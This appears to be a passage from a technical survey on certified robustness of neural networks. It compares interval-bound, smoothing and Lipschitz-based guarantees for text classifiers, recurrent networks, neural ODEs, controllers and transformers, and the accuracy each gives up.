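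An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads one word at a time and updates a memory. It multiplies the signals that enter and leave this memory by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network also computes from the text. To bound such a product, Jia and colleagues multiply each end point of the gate's range by each end point of the signal's range and keep the lowest and highest of the four results. A gate between 0.2 and 0.8 and a signal between −1 and 2 give a product between −0.8 and 1.6. The true range may be narrower, since the word that sets the gate to 0.8 may not be the one that produces a signal of −1. The limits on the memory also carry over from word to word, so they can loosen at each step of a 200-word review.

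Transformers, the architecture of current language models, combine words by attention, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weighted values. The weights always sum to 1, but interval arithmetic does not account for this. If a text has three words whose attention scores each lie between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.16 and 0.58. When all three words have the value 1, the output is exactly 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.47 to 1.73, and this kind of overestimate can recur in every layer.

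### The first certified text classifiers

Jia and colleagues trained bag-of-words, convolutional and LSTM classifiers on IMDB. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier and one with attention on SNLI, where the task is to predict whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Each word had at most eight substitutes, taken from its nearest neighbours in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart. They used a language model to exclude substitutes that made the text implausible. On SNLI, only the second sentence could change.

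The certified training followed the method of Gowal and colleagues for images, with boxes that grew from single points to full size. On IMDB, accuracy under attack was 8% after normal training, 35% after training on extra texts with random substitutions, and 75% after certified training. On SNLI the three figures were 41%, 71% and 75%. The extra texts helped much more on SNLI, where only one short sentence changes and random substitutions cover more of the perturbation set.

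In the same year, Po-Sen Huang and colleagues used interval bounds to certify classifiers against typing errors that replace a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that if any character may change, a box around the characters has to allow changes at every position at once. If any character can also replace any other, the box contains every text of the same length, however few changes the attacker may make. Huang's group instead ran the first layers on every text with one replacement and drew the box around the results, after the network had combined all positions. They could then enlarge this box to cover several replacements. The method was practical because keyboard neighbours are few. There were at most 206 versions of a text in SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews,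 and 722 in AG-News, a set of short news items.

In 2020, Xu and colleagues made certified training less dependent on the architecture with auto_LiRPA, a program that automatically derives linear bounds from a network's operations. They used it to train an LSTM and a transformer as well as image networks. In 2021, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni presented a method for LSTM classifiers that handles a small number of changes to the text, including removing very common words and duplicating words.

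Deep text classifiers remained hard to certify. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) notes that interval bounds are poorly suited to deep networks such as transformers. Its method applies the bounds only to a shallow encoder, which turns the text into a vector. A deep classifier then classifies many noisy copies of this vector, and a majority vote decides the label, as in randomised smoothing.

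IBP limits how far any allowed substitution can move the vector, and the vote gives a radius within which the answer stays the same. The classifier is guaranteed to be robust if the first distance does not exceed the second. Suppose the encoder has 100 outputs and substitutions can move each by at most 0.05. The vector then moves by at most √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5. With noise of standard deviation 1 and two classes, about 69% of the votes are enough. If each output can move by up to 0.1, the vector can move by up to 1.0, and the required share rises to about 84%.

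Training penalises the encoder when word substitutions can move the vector farther than the distance within which the vote is guaranteed to hold. Shrinking the vector alone would not solve this, because the noise would then hide the differences between texts. Zhao and colleagues certified 76.5% of IMDB reviews against word substitutions, 7.2 percentage points more than the next best method. The deep classifier can be a transformer, since smoothing works with any design.

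### Character edits

Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify convolutional classifiers against insertions, deletions and replacements of any character. The smallest number of such edits that turns one text into another is called the Levenshtein distance. Their method, LipsLev, limits how much the gap between two class scores can change per edit:

change in gap ≤ G × number of edits,

where G is the product of one constant for the character vectors, one for each convolutional layer and one for the output weights. The constant for the character vectors is the largest change one edit can cause. For an insertion or deletion this is the length of a character's vector, and for a replacement it is the distance between two vectors. The constant for a convolutional layer adds up the sizes of all positions in its filter, because each character passes through every position as the filter slides along the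 text.

With G = 1, a gap of 2.3 is enough to prove that no two edits can change the answer. Normally trained networks on SST-2 had values of G between 129 and 2,850, depending on the measure of vector length, and LipsLev proved nothing about them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, which keeps G at 1 or below.

On 1,000 held-out SST-2 examples, this lowered clean accuracy by 20.5 to 26.2 points between networks compared under the same measure of length. Normally trained networks with a single convolutional layer reached 86.1% to 89.0%, and the constrained networks reached 62.8% to 66.6%. Giving every text the same answer would score 55.7%, so the constrained networks lost about two thirds or more of the normal networks' advantage over that baseline.

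The loss may be somewhat smaller on new sentences. The SST-2 training set contains many phrases cut from the same sentences, so a held-out phrase often resembles a training phrase. This probably helps the normally trained network most. On the separate test sentences, the best constrained network reached 69.95% accuracy.

The constant answer is also a useful baseline for certified accuracy. No edit can change it, so its certified accuracy on the held-out examples is also 55.7%, compared with 7.2% to 10.7% for the constrained networks. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues penalized G instead of setting a fixed limit on it, a weak penalty left clean accuracy at 80.8% or more, but none of the networks' answers could be certified. The strongest penalty raised certified accuracy to as much as 55.7%, but only because the networks had come close to ignoring the text.

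Researchers can check every version of a text that differs from it by a single edit, because there are few enough of them. The longest SST-2 sentence has 33,742 such versions and the longest AG-News item has 85,686. Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked them all for every network, which gave the exact share of texts on which each network is robust to a single edit. Researchers do not know the exact share for the image classifiers. The table shows the constrained network with the highest clean accuracy on each data set.

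| Data set | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Exact robust accuracy | Proved with IBP | Proved with LipsLev |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.20% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% |
| SST-2 | 69.95% | 48.81% | 48.78% | 16.06% | 14.57% |
| IMDB | 74.57% | 67.43% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% |

The attack overstated robustness by at most 0.13 points. Searching all single edits of a text is much easier than searching a continuous region in 3,072 dimensions, so this result does not show that attacks on images are equally reliable.

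Most of the missing proofs on SST-2 are cases where the network is robust but LipsLev's bound is too loose to prove it. The network is robust on 48.78% of the sentences, and LipsLev proves this for fewer than a third of those. IBP proved slightly more on SST-2 and far more on IMDB, but it took longer than checking every altered text, because it first has to run part of the network on all of them. LipsLev needs one run of the network and took less than a hundredth of a second, while checking every altered text took 4 seconds on SST-2 and 130 seconds on IMDB.

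LipsLev's advantage is at larger edit distances, since the longest SST-2 sentence already has several hundred million versions at two edits. It proved 13.93% of AG-News items robust to two edits. On a fake-news detection dataset of long articles, a network with 95.9% clean accuracy had a certified accuracy of 88.9% at one edit, 76.0% at two and 4.3% at ten. Longer texts were generally easier to certify, probably because a single character matters less to their meaning. In SST-2, the certified sentences averaged 127 characters and the others 98.

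Adding convolutional layers lowered both clean and certified accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suspect that the training signal fades as it passes back through the constrained layers. They give three reasons the method does not yet extend to transformers. Most transformers first group characters into larger units, and one edit can change the grouping. Transformers that read single characters perform poorly on these tasks. Attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant unless it is modified. Nobody seems to have published certified training of a text transformer with computed bounds in 2025 or 2026, and recent work on transformers uses smoothing instead.

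### Deleting most of the words

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) starts from RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, and smooths it by deleting words at random. It makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes each word in each copy with probability ψ, classifies the shortened copies and takes a majority vote. The guarantee covers insertions and replacements as well as deletions.

Suppose an attacker replaces r words. In a share ψʳ of the copies, all the replaced words disappear, and these copies look exactly like copies of the original text. If a share μ of the original copies gets the correct label, the share for the changed text is therefore at least about

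μ − (1 − ψʳ).

With two classes, the answer is safe while this stays above one half. If every original copy gets the correct label and ψ is 0.9, the guarantee covers six replacements, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. At ψ = 0.95 it covers thirteen, and at ψ = 0.5 it covers none. A useful guarantee therefore requires a classifier that can classify text correctly from a tenth of the words or fewer. Insertions and deletions never weaken the guarantee more than replacements do.

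Earlier methods deleted the same share of every text. AdaptDel deletes more from long texts, which have more words to spare:

ψ = the larger of ψ_min and 1 − k/(number of words).

For IMDB with ψ_min = 0.9, k is 23. A 460-word review keeps about 23 words, a deletion rate of 95%, while a 100-word review keeps about ten, a rate of 90%.

The table gives the clean accuracy of AdaptDel for several values of ψ_min, followed by the average number of word edits that the guarantee covers, counting zero for texts that the classifier gets wrong. Yelp contains restaurant and business reviews with one to five stars, SpamAssassin contains emails, and LUN contains news items to sort by reliability. (The main results table in the paper gives two of the data sets the wrong names, but a second table with the same values shows which is which.)

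| Minimum deletion rate | Yelp | IMDB | SpamAssassin | LUN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa without smoothing | 69.25% | 93.48% | 98.02% | 99.16% |
| 50% | 67.89%, 0.16 | 94.64%, 0.34 | 98.15%, 0.53 | 99.32%, 0.53 |
| 80% | 63.13%, 0.61 | 90.59%, 1.61 | 97.98%, 3.20 | 98.74%, 2.96 |
| 90% | 56.98%, 0.99 | 87.99%, 2.86 | 97.73%, 6.25 | 97.88%, 5.65 |
| 95% | 48.40%, 1.41 | 85.25%, 4.26 | 97.69%, 11.58 | 96.19%, 9.64 |

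At a minimum rate of 90%, smoothing lowers accuracy by 12.27 points on Yelp, 5.49 on IMDB, 1.28 on LUN and 0.29 on SpamAssassin. The network and training procedure are the same for all four, so most of the variation comes from the task. On SpamAssassin, even a rate of 95% lowers accuracy by only 0.33 points, or about eight emails out of 2,378. Signs of spam probably occur throughout an email, so a few surviving words are enough. On Yelp, telling four stars from five may depend on a single phrase, which is easily lost when a review of average length keeps only 13 of its 134 words at the 90% rate.

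Yelp also has the weakest guarantees. With every smoothing method that Huang and colleagues tested at the main settings, at least half of the reviews were either misclassified or had no guarantee against even one edit.

Huang and colleagues report that AdaptDel loses 0 to 2% in clean accuracy relative to two other smoothing methods, but smoothing has already lowered the accuracy of those methods. On IMDB, for example, AdaptDel is 0.27 points below the better of the two and 5.49 points below plain RoBERTa.

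Plain RoBERTa may not be the strongest baseline. The smoothed classifier with a minimum deletion rate of 50% beats it by 1.16 points on IMDB. Evidently, training on shortened texts and voting over many copies can improve accuracy, and a user who wants no guarantee could still do both. Raising the minimum deletion rate from 50% to 90% lowers accuracy on IMDB by 6.65 points.

AdaptDel+ refines AdaptDel by choosing the number of surviving words separately for each range of text lengths. It roughly doubles the average radius on SpamAssassin and LUN, to 12.35 and 10.69 edits, with clean accuracies of 96.93% and 95.09%. But raising AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate to 95% gives radii of 11.58 and 9.64 with higher clean accuracy than AdaptDel+, so much of the gain seems to come from deleting more words.

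RoBERTa keeps most of its accuracy partly because Huang and colleagues train it on shortened texts. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied an earlier deletion method, at a 90% deletion rate, to convolutional networks they had already trained, clean accuracy on AG-News fell from 74.80% to 48.20%.

The accuracy lost to robustness is harder to separate from the accuracy lost to provability in text classifiers than in image classifiers. Huang and colleagues compared AdaptDel, a provably robust method, with FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, on 200 IMDB reviews. FreeLB had 94.0% accuracy before any attack, with no visible loss from the training, but an attack that replaces important words with similar ones reduced it to 10.0%. The same attack reduced AdaptDel from 86.0% to 48.5%. FreeLB did better against two attacks that also insert words, with 73.0% and 73.5% accuracy compared with AdaptDel's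 66.0% and 66.5%. Because of its weakness to word replacement, FreeLB is not robust enough to serve as a baseline for measuring the additional loss from provability.

### Smoothing a model through its interface

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) smooths a language model without retraining it or needing access to its weights. First, a language model reduces a text to its most informative words. A program then makes 1,000 copies, replaces some of the words in each with synonyms, and discards copies whose meaning seems to differ from that of the largest group. The model classifies the remaining copies, and the majority label becomes the prediction.

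With ChatGPT-3.5, the average guarantee covered 1.58 word substitutions on SST-2, 3.51 on AG-News, and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The clean accuracies are for another model, Vicuna, which reached 91.0% on SST-2 and 84.3% on AG-News. Wang and colleagues do not report Vicuna's accuracy without smoothing, so we don't know how much accuracy it lost in exchange for the guarantee.

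The comparison shows that the choice of noise affects clean accuracy. When a program replaced words with blanks, Vicuna reached only 84.2% on SST-2 and 82.3% on AG-News. Replacing words with synonyms, a gentler kind of noise, gave 6.8 and 2.0 points more. Shortening the texts lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on AG-News but did not lower it on SST-2.

But gentler noise makes the guarantee harder to justify. The proof relies on two texts producing the same copy once the program replaces every word that differs between them. This is true when the replacements are blanks, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so an attacker who changes the word can also change the synonym. The guarantee also applies to the shortened text, whereas an attacker edits the full text and might influence which words are kept.

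The guarantee also assumes a value for γ, a factor between 0 and 1 that describes how stable the model's answers are under such replacements. Suppose a shortened text has 20 words, each copy keeps four of them, there are two classes and every copy gets the same label. The formula then certifies two substitutions if γ = 1 and 16 if γ = 0.5. The guarantee is valid only if γ is high enough for every text that an attacker could produce, and testing a sample of texts cannot establish this.

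### The cost of giving up pretrained models

A user who chooses a small classifier because it is easier to certify also gives up the accuracy of a large pretrained one. On IMDB, the best constrained character network had 74.57% clean accuracy, 18.91 points lower than RoBERTa without smoothing and 13.42 points lower than RoBERTa with AdaptDel at 90%. The character network was evaluated on the first 1,000 test reviews and RoBERTa on all 25,000, but the gaps are far too large for that difference to explain them.

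The smoothed transformer's kind of protection is at least as strong, apart from a small chance of error. Changing one character alters one word, or counts as at most two word edits if it adds or removes a space. A guarantee against two word edits therefore covers every single-character edit, and the average guarantee for RoBERTa on IMDB covers 2.86 word edits. Huang and colleagues allow a 5% chance that a guarantee is wrong, which is higher than is usual for images.

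The clean accuracy of the older interval-based classifiers is at least as high as their accuracy under attack or their certified accuracy, so either figure puts an upper limit on the total loss. The IMDB classifiers of Jia and colleagues are 75% accurate under attack, so their clean accuracy is at most about 18 points below RoBERTa's. The classifier of Zhao and colleagues has 76.5% certified accuracy, so its clean accuracy is at most about 17 points below RoBERTa's. These limits include the whole effect of using an older or smaller model.

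Only two of these comparisons isolate the effect of certification reasonably well. Huang and colleagues compare the same RoBERTa with and without smoothing, and find that smoothing lowers accuracy by 0.3 to 12 points. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare the same convolutional network with and without a limit on G, and find that the limit lowers accuracy by more than 20 points. The methods cannot be ranked from these results, because the networks, data sets and edits all differ. The results also cannot be compared with those for synonyms, where an attacker may change every word but only to a similar one.

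A fair comparison of architectures would use the same data set and list of synonyms throughout. Researchers would train a bag-of-words classifier, a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer of similar size, each once normally and once with certified training. They would train the transformer from random weights as well as from pretrained ones, because a gain from pretraining could otherwise be mistaken for an advantage of the architecture.

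Text also allows an experiment that image researchers cannot do. When the attacker may make only one edit, researchers can check every possible edit against any classifier, including a large transformer. The longest SST-2 sentence needs 33,742 runs of the classifier, about seven times the 5,000 that Huang and colleagues use to smooth a single text. Researchers could train RoBERTa on the worst single edit of each sentence, which they can find exactly, and then check every edit of every test sentence. This training would not favour networks that are easy to verify, so any clean accuracy lost would be due to robustness alone. Certifying the same transformer by interval bounds or smoothing, at the same robust accuracy, would then show how much more accuracy is lost to the method of proof.

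## What recurrent networks, controllers and language models lose

A recurrent network applies the same layer at every step of a sequence and passes its result, the hidden state, to the next step. A controller chooses an action, the system it controls responds, and the response becomes the controller's next input. In both cases, a verifier has to carry its bounds through the same computation many times, and any looseness in the bounds at one step carries over to the next.

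### How bounds widen from step to step

Lin and colleagues illustrate this in *T4V* with a point that moves around a circle. Each step turns it by 45 degrees:

new x₁ = 0.707x₁ + 0.707x₂,
new x₂ = −0.707x₁ + 0.707x₂.

Suppose each starting coordinate is uncertain by ±ε, so the possible starting points fill a square. Rotating the square by 45° does not change its size, but IBP can only represent the rotated square by an upright box around it. The next step rotates this whole box, including corners that no point can reach. IBP uses the absolute values of the rotation weights, so the half-width after the first step is 0.707ε + 0.707ε, and it grows by a factor of √2 at every step.

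| Steps | Half-width of the smallest upright box around the true set | Half-width from IBP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | ε | ε |
| 1 | 1.41ε | 1.41ε |
| 2 | ε | 2ε |
| 4 | ε | 4ε |
| 8 | ε | 16ε |

After eight steps every point is back where it started, but the IBP box is 16 times too wide. Smaller steps make this worse. A one-degree turn widens the box by only 1.7%, but a full circle takes 360 of these turns and leaves the box about 480 times too wide.

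Training can stop the growth by making the network forget earlier inputs. If each step also shrinks the state by a factor of √2, the box keeps its size, but after eight steps only a sixteenth of the original signal is left. A network that forgets this quickly would do badly on any task that depends on much earlier inputs.

A network can also avoid this growth without forgetting, by storing the point differently. A network with eight memory cells instead of two could follow the same path by computing the first coordinate of all eight positions at the start and then passing each value to the neighbouring cell at every step. The second coordinate is always the first coordinate of the position two steps later, so the cells hold both coordinates of every position. Each cell receives exactly one value and nothing has to cancel, so IBP is exact however long the sequence is.

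### Gates and curved functions

LSTMs and the closely related GRUs (gated recurrent units) multiply their memory by a gate at every step. If both numbers are positive, and the verifier knows the memory to within r and the gate to within s, the half-width of the product is

gate centre × r + memory centre × s.

Multiplying a memory of 1 ± 0.1 by a gate of 0.9 ± 0.1 gives a range of 0.72 to 1.10, so the memory's half-width grows from 0.1 to 0.19 in a single step.

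The true range can be far narrower than the computed one when the gate depends on the memory. If the gate closes as the memory grows, with gate = 1.9 − memory, the product always lies between 0.88 and 0.9025, and the computed range is 17 times as wide as the true one. Such a gate is useful because it keeps the memory steady, but interval arithmetic treats its corrections as extra uncertainty.

Tighter methods keep track of such dependencies. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) builds on zonotopes, which describe each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms that each lie between −1 and 1. Multiples of the same term can cancel, so a zonotope follows the rotating square exactly. The remaining looseness comes from curved functions such as tanh, which a zonotope has to enclose between two parallel lines. A wider range of inputs pushes these lines further apart.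 For tanh, they are 0.08 apart for inputs from 0 to 1 and 0.28 apart for inputs from 0 to 2.

The parallel lines also allow values that tanh cannot produce. For inputs from 0 to 2, the upper line rises to 1.25, although tanh never exceeds 1. Zhang and colleagues intersect the zonotope with an ordinary box, which lowers the upper limit to 0.96 in this example. On one LSTM that classifies film reviews, this raised the share of texts proved robust from 6.80% to 14.81% in the same time. On a GRU of the same size, the share rose only from 17.38% to 17.83%. They attribute the difference to the larger number of curved functions in an LSTM.

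### Guarantees for one word and for every word

Zhang and colleagues trained recurrent classifiers with 32 or 64 hidden neurons on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, Yelp reviews, and online comments that may be toxic. They allowed every coordinate of every word vector to shift by up to 0.03, or 0.05 for the comments. Most of the vectors this allows do not correspond to any word, so the guarantee concerns an attacker who can change the vectors directly.

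Earlier certification methods for recurrent networks covered only attacks that change one word of a text. Zhang and colleagues turned one, POPQORN, into a training method and compared it with their own. The table gives results for the networks with 32 neurons. "Simple" means a recurrent network without gates. The last column gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Network and data | Normal training | Certified training, one word | Adversarial training | Certified training, all words |
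| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, Rotten Tomatoes | 75.00% | 76.01% | 73.41% | 67.58%, 65.29% |
| LSTM, Rotten Tomatoes | 75.24% | 74.77% | 75.95% | 73.94%, 65.29% |
| GRU, Rotten Tomatoes | 75.46% | 74.10% | 75.67% | 73.72%, 64.58% |
| Simple, comments | 88.24% | 89.60% | 88.28% | 87.07%, 76.41% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 79.83% | 79.71% | 76.36% | 72.39%, 66.39% |
| GRU, Yelp | 79.13% | 78.61% | 75.80% | 71.34%, 66.93% |

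Training for robustness to one changed word moved clean accuracy by at most 1.36 points in either direction, while training for robustness to changes in all words lowered it by 1.17 to 7.79 points. Some of this difference would remain even with exact bounds. For example, if each of 20 words can change the gap between two scores by 0.1, guaranteeing the prediction against a change to one word requires a gap of 0.1, and guaranteeing it against changes to all 20 requires a gap of 2. The two training methods also compute their bounds differently, so the number of changed words may not explain the whole difference.

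Gates do not seem to increase the accuracy loss, even though they are harder to bound. On Rotten Tomatoes, the simple network lost 7.42 points, while the gated networks, an LSTM and a GRU, each lost less than two.

The same gated networks lose several times as much accuracy on Yelp as on Rotten Tomatoes. Yelp's longer reviews probably don't explain the difference, because the LSTM took about 0.08 seconds of training per text on Yelp and 0.09 on Rotten Tomatoes, which suggests that the networks read about the same number of words from each text.

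For normally trained networks of both sizes, the verifier proved at most 0.47% of texts robust on every data set.

The certified accuracies in the table may be too high. Zhang and colleagues also tested the networks with an attack that adapts to each defence, apparently at the same radii. It reduced the simple network's accuracy on comments to 36.56%, although the verifier had supposedly proved 76.41% of the comments robust. A valid proof rules out every successful attack inside the perturbation set, so both figures cannot be right for the same texts and the same set. All eight networks that they trained with RNN-Guard and attacked in this way show the same contradiction. Either the attack went beyond the set, or the two tests used different texts, or some of the proofs are invalid. None of these explanations would change the clean accuracies.

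These classifiers are also weak by current standards. The normally trained LSTM is 79.83% accurate at telling positive Yelp reviews from negative ones, while RoBERTa without smoothing is 93.48% accurate on the similar IMDB task.

### Neural ODEs on images and patient records

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a network that computes how fast a state changes. A solver starts from the input and follows this rate through time in many small steps, running the same network at each one. In *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023) trained neural ODEs to be verifiable on both images and time series.

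The solver causes a difficulty that other networks do not have, because it usually chooses the length of each step from an estimate of its own error. A slightly different input can therefore lead to different steps, and there are infinitely many possible paths. Zeqiri and colleagues allow the solver only to keep the step length, multiply it by a fixed whole number such as 2, or divide it by that number. The number of possible paths is then finite but still grows exponentially with time, so they merge all paths that arrive at the same time with the same step length and keep one range that covers them all. This reduces the work to slightly more than quadratic, but the merged range is looser than the separate ones. In practice, an attack at radius 0.1 could alter the solver's steps for 98.9% of MNIST images after normal training and for 73.4% after certified training.

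On MNIST, certified training for a radius of 0.11 lowered a neural ODE's clean accuracy from 98.8% to 95.5%, and the verifier proved 89.0% of images robust at a radius of 0.1. CNN7 trained with IBP for a radius of 0.1 loses 0.63 points of clean accuracy and has 98.26% certified accuracy. Both networks receive the whole image at once, so they have the same number of perturbed inputs. The solver's repeated steps could explain why the neural ODE loses more accuracy, but it also has only two convolutional layers and differs from CNN7 in other ways.

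On Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy fell from 88.6% to 75.1% at the same training radius, and adversarial training accounts for 7.7 of the 13.5 points lost. The verifier proved 62.5% of the Fashion-MNIST images robust at radius 0.1 for the network trained to be verifiable. It proved no images robust in either dataset for the networks trained normally or adversarially.

The time series come from PhysioNet, a collection of 8,000 patient records, each covering up to 48 hours, with 35 kinds of measurement. A recurrent network reads the record, and a neural ODE then carries the network's state forward to the time of the forecast. The task is to predict the last measurement without seeing the 6, 12 or 24 hours before it. Forecasts have no correct class, so Zeqiri and colleagues instead require the error to stay below 1.1 times the original error plus 0.01 when the readings change by up to ε.

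| Hours withheld | Average error, normal training | Average error, training radius 0.1 | Average error, training radius 0.2 | Proved robust at ε = 0.1, by training radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.474 | 0.511 | 0.576 | 60.4%, 93.1% |
| 12 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.529 | 55.8%, 80.3% |
| 24 | 0.512 | 0.515 | 0.537 | 68.0%, 89.4% |

Most measurements are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so these errors are about half a standard deviation. At a training radius of 0.1, certified training raised the error by 7.8% with 6 hours withheld, 2.0% with 12 hours and 0.6% with 24. The shares of forecasts proved robust are of little use without the errors, because a forecast that ignored the patient's readings would always satisfy the guarantee.

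The loss is largest for the shortest forecast, so it does not come from running the neural ODE for a long time. Zeqiri and colleagues suspect that the cause is the number of readings. When only 6 hours are withheld, the recurrent part of the network processes more readings, which gives the bounds more steps in which to loosen. Another possible explanation is that a short forecast depends most on the latest readings, and a robust network cannot rely too heavily on any reading.

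At a training radius of 0.2, the network with 6 hours withheld had a larger error than the one with 24 hours withheld. In principle it could have ignored the additional 18 hours of readings and forecast just as well, with the same guarantee, so its larger error suggests a failure of training rather than a limit set by the task. The evidence is not conclusive, because more of this network's forecasts were also proved robust and its error varied considerably between runs.

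### Rules about time, and controllers

Properties other than robustness also matter for a network that acts over time. In *Scalable Neural Learning for Verifiable Consistency with Temporal Specifications*, Dathathri and colleagues (2019) extended training with verified bounds to recurrent networks and to rules about whole sequences, such as requiring a robot to visit a charging station regularly or a language model to end its sentences within a set length. They report that normally trained networks often broke such rules, while their own networks provably kept them and still performed well.

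Rules that require something to happen at some time introduce another kind of looseness into verification. Suppose a robot must reach a charger within five steps. It starts three, four or five metres away, moves one metre per step and drives on after touching the charger. It always arrives in time, but at a different step from each starting point, so a verifier that bounds each step separately cannot prove the rule unless it splits the starting points into cases. A robot that waited at the charger until the fifth step would be easier to verify, but it would waste time.

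For a controller, the counterpart of clean accuracy is its reward, a score for how well it does its task. Good control can itself make bounds loose. Suppose a heating controller corrects half of the temperature error at each step:

new error = error − 0.5 × error.

The true error halves at every step, but a verifier that bounds the room and the controller separately adds the two widths, so its interval grows by a factor of 1.5. After ten steps, the true error is about a thousandth of what it was at the start, while the interval is 58 times as wide. The interval would grow more slowly if the controller corrected a smaller share of the error, and would stay the same only if the controller did nothing, so training against such a bound would reward inaction.

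Verifiers for controllers avoid some of this by approximating the network with a polynomial and tracking the error. Lin and colleagues suggest measuring how much reward a controller loses when it is made easier to verify this way, but they tested their method only on images. They also expect a difficulty that image classifiers do not have: verification over many steps is likely to fail if the controller is not robust, even if a verifier can handle the network on its own.

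*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) converts a trained recurrent network into a finite-state controller. The network acts in a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a decision problem in which an agent cannot see the full state of its surroundings and so needs a memory. The network's memory is a list of real numbers, which a second network rounds to one of a fixed number of values. The controller is then a table that gives an action and a new memory value for each combination of memory value and observation. Together with a model of the surroundings, this table forms a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with known probabilities. Existing tools can check rules about behaviour over time on Markov chains with up to billions of states. Because the method uses no bounds, no looseness builds up from step to step.

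An earlier paper on the method, *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), reports results within 2% of the optimal benchmark values. The equivalent of a classifier's accuracy loss would be the reward of the recurrent network minus the reward of the controller extracted from it, which the 2% figure does not measure. The proof applies to the extracted controller, not the network, and holds only if the model of the environment is correct.

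### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Language models predict the next word, or part of a word, from the text so far. Most are transformers, and the attention in a standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*.

In the simplest case each word is a single number, and the output at word i is an average of all the words in which word j has a weight proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). Take three words with the values 0, s and −s, and consider the output at the first. Its own value is 0, so all three weights are equal and the output is 0. If that value changes from 0 to a very small number t, the weights shift towards one of the other words, and the output changes by about

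(2s² + 1)/3 × t.

The output changes by t when s = 1, by 67t when s = 10, and by 6,667t when s = 100. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no finite constant bounds the rate of change for every s. Kim and colleagues show that, in general, the formula for this rate includes the variance of the words, which has no upper limit.

If the inputs stay within a bounded region, the Lipschitz constant is finite but depends on the size of the region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the known bounds for standard attention grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence.

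Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention that has a finite constant for all inputs. It sets the weights by the distance between two words instead of their product, so a word with the value 0 no longer gives equal weight to everything. Their bound still grows with the number of words N, roughly as √N·log N in the ℓ2 norm and as log N in the ℓ∞ norm. With the same weight matrices, going from 100 to 10,000 words raises the ℓ2 bound by a factor of about 23 and the ℓ∞ bound by a factor of about 2.4. Across twelve layers, the factor of 2.4 per layer multiplies to more than 30,000.

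### Next-word accuracy under a Lipschitz bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers while limiting their Lipschitz bounds throughout training. They changed the attention and the connections between layers so that each part has a finite Lipschitz constant, and they capped the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. Adding and multiplying the bounds of the parts gives a bound for the whole network.

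The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, affects how well this works. Muon, a recent optimiser, limits how far one training step can stretch a matrix. Weight decay shrinks the matrix slightly at each step, and the two effects balance at a known size. With learning rate η and decay λ, the largest stretching factor w settles where

w = w(1 − λη) + η,

so it cannot exceed 1/λ. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, a small network trained with Muon and capped weights had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while one trained with a more common optimiser had a bound of 7,618.8. Both had about 45% clean accuracy, and the network with the lower bound kept more of it under attack. Much of the larger bound was therefore unnecessary for that accuracy, although 45% is low for this data set.

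The loss was much larger on text from the internet. A transformer with 145 million parameters and no Lipschitz bound predicted the next token, a word or part of a word, correctly 39.4% of the time. With a bound below 10, accuracy was 18.2 points lower, at 21.2%. Newhouse and colleagues matched the unbounded model's accuracy only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to prove anything useful. With a gap of 5 between the two highest scores, the certified ℓ2 radius would be about 10⁻²⁶³·⁵. The network is probably far less sensitive than the bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unbounded network.

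A small bound does not certify predictions on its own either. Dividing every score of the 39.4% network by 10²⁶⁴ would reduce its bound to 1 without changing its accuracy, but the gaps between scores would shrink by the same factor, so the certified radii would be as useless as before. The fall from 39.4% to 21.2% therefore shows the effect of training under a tight bound. To measure how much accuracy is lost in exchange for a guarantee, one would also need to know how many predictions the guarantee protects and at what radius.

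Useful certified radii are harder to reach in next-word prediction than in image classification. An image usually has one correct label, and training can push its score far above the others. Many sentences have several plausible continuations, and the loss is lowest when the network gives each one its true probability. If the two likeliest words have probabilities of 50% and 25%, the gap between their scores should be ln 2, or about 0.69. Even with a Lipschitz bound of 10, this gap certifies an ℓ2 radius of only 0.05.

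A language model also has to be sensitive to some changes in its input. The next word after "the capital of France is" has to change when "France" becomes "Spain", so a useful perturbation set has to exclude substitutions like this.

A guarantee for a longer continuation needs a proof for every word in it, because a changed word becomes part of the input for all later words. If each word had a 99% chance of being provable, independently of the others, a 100-word continuation would be provable 37% of the time.

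### Measuring the effect of length

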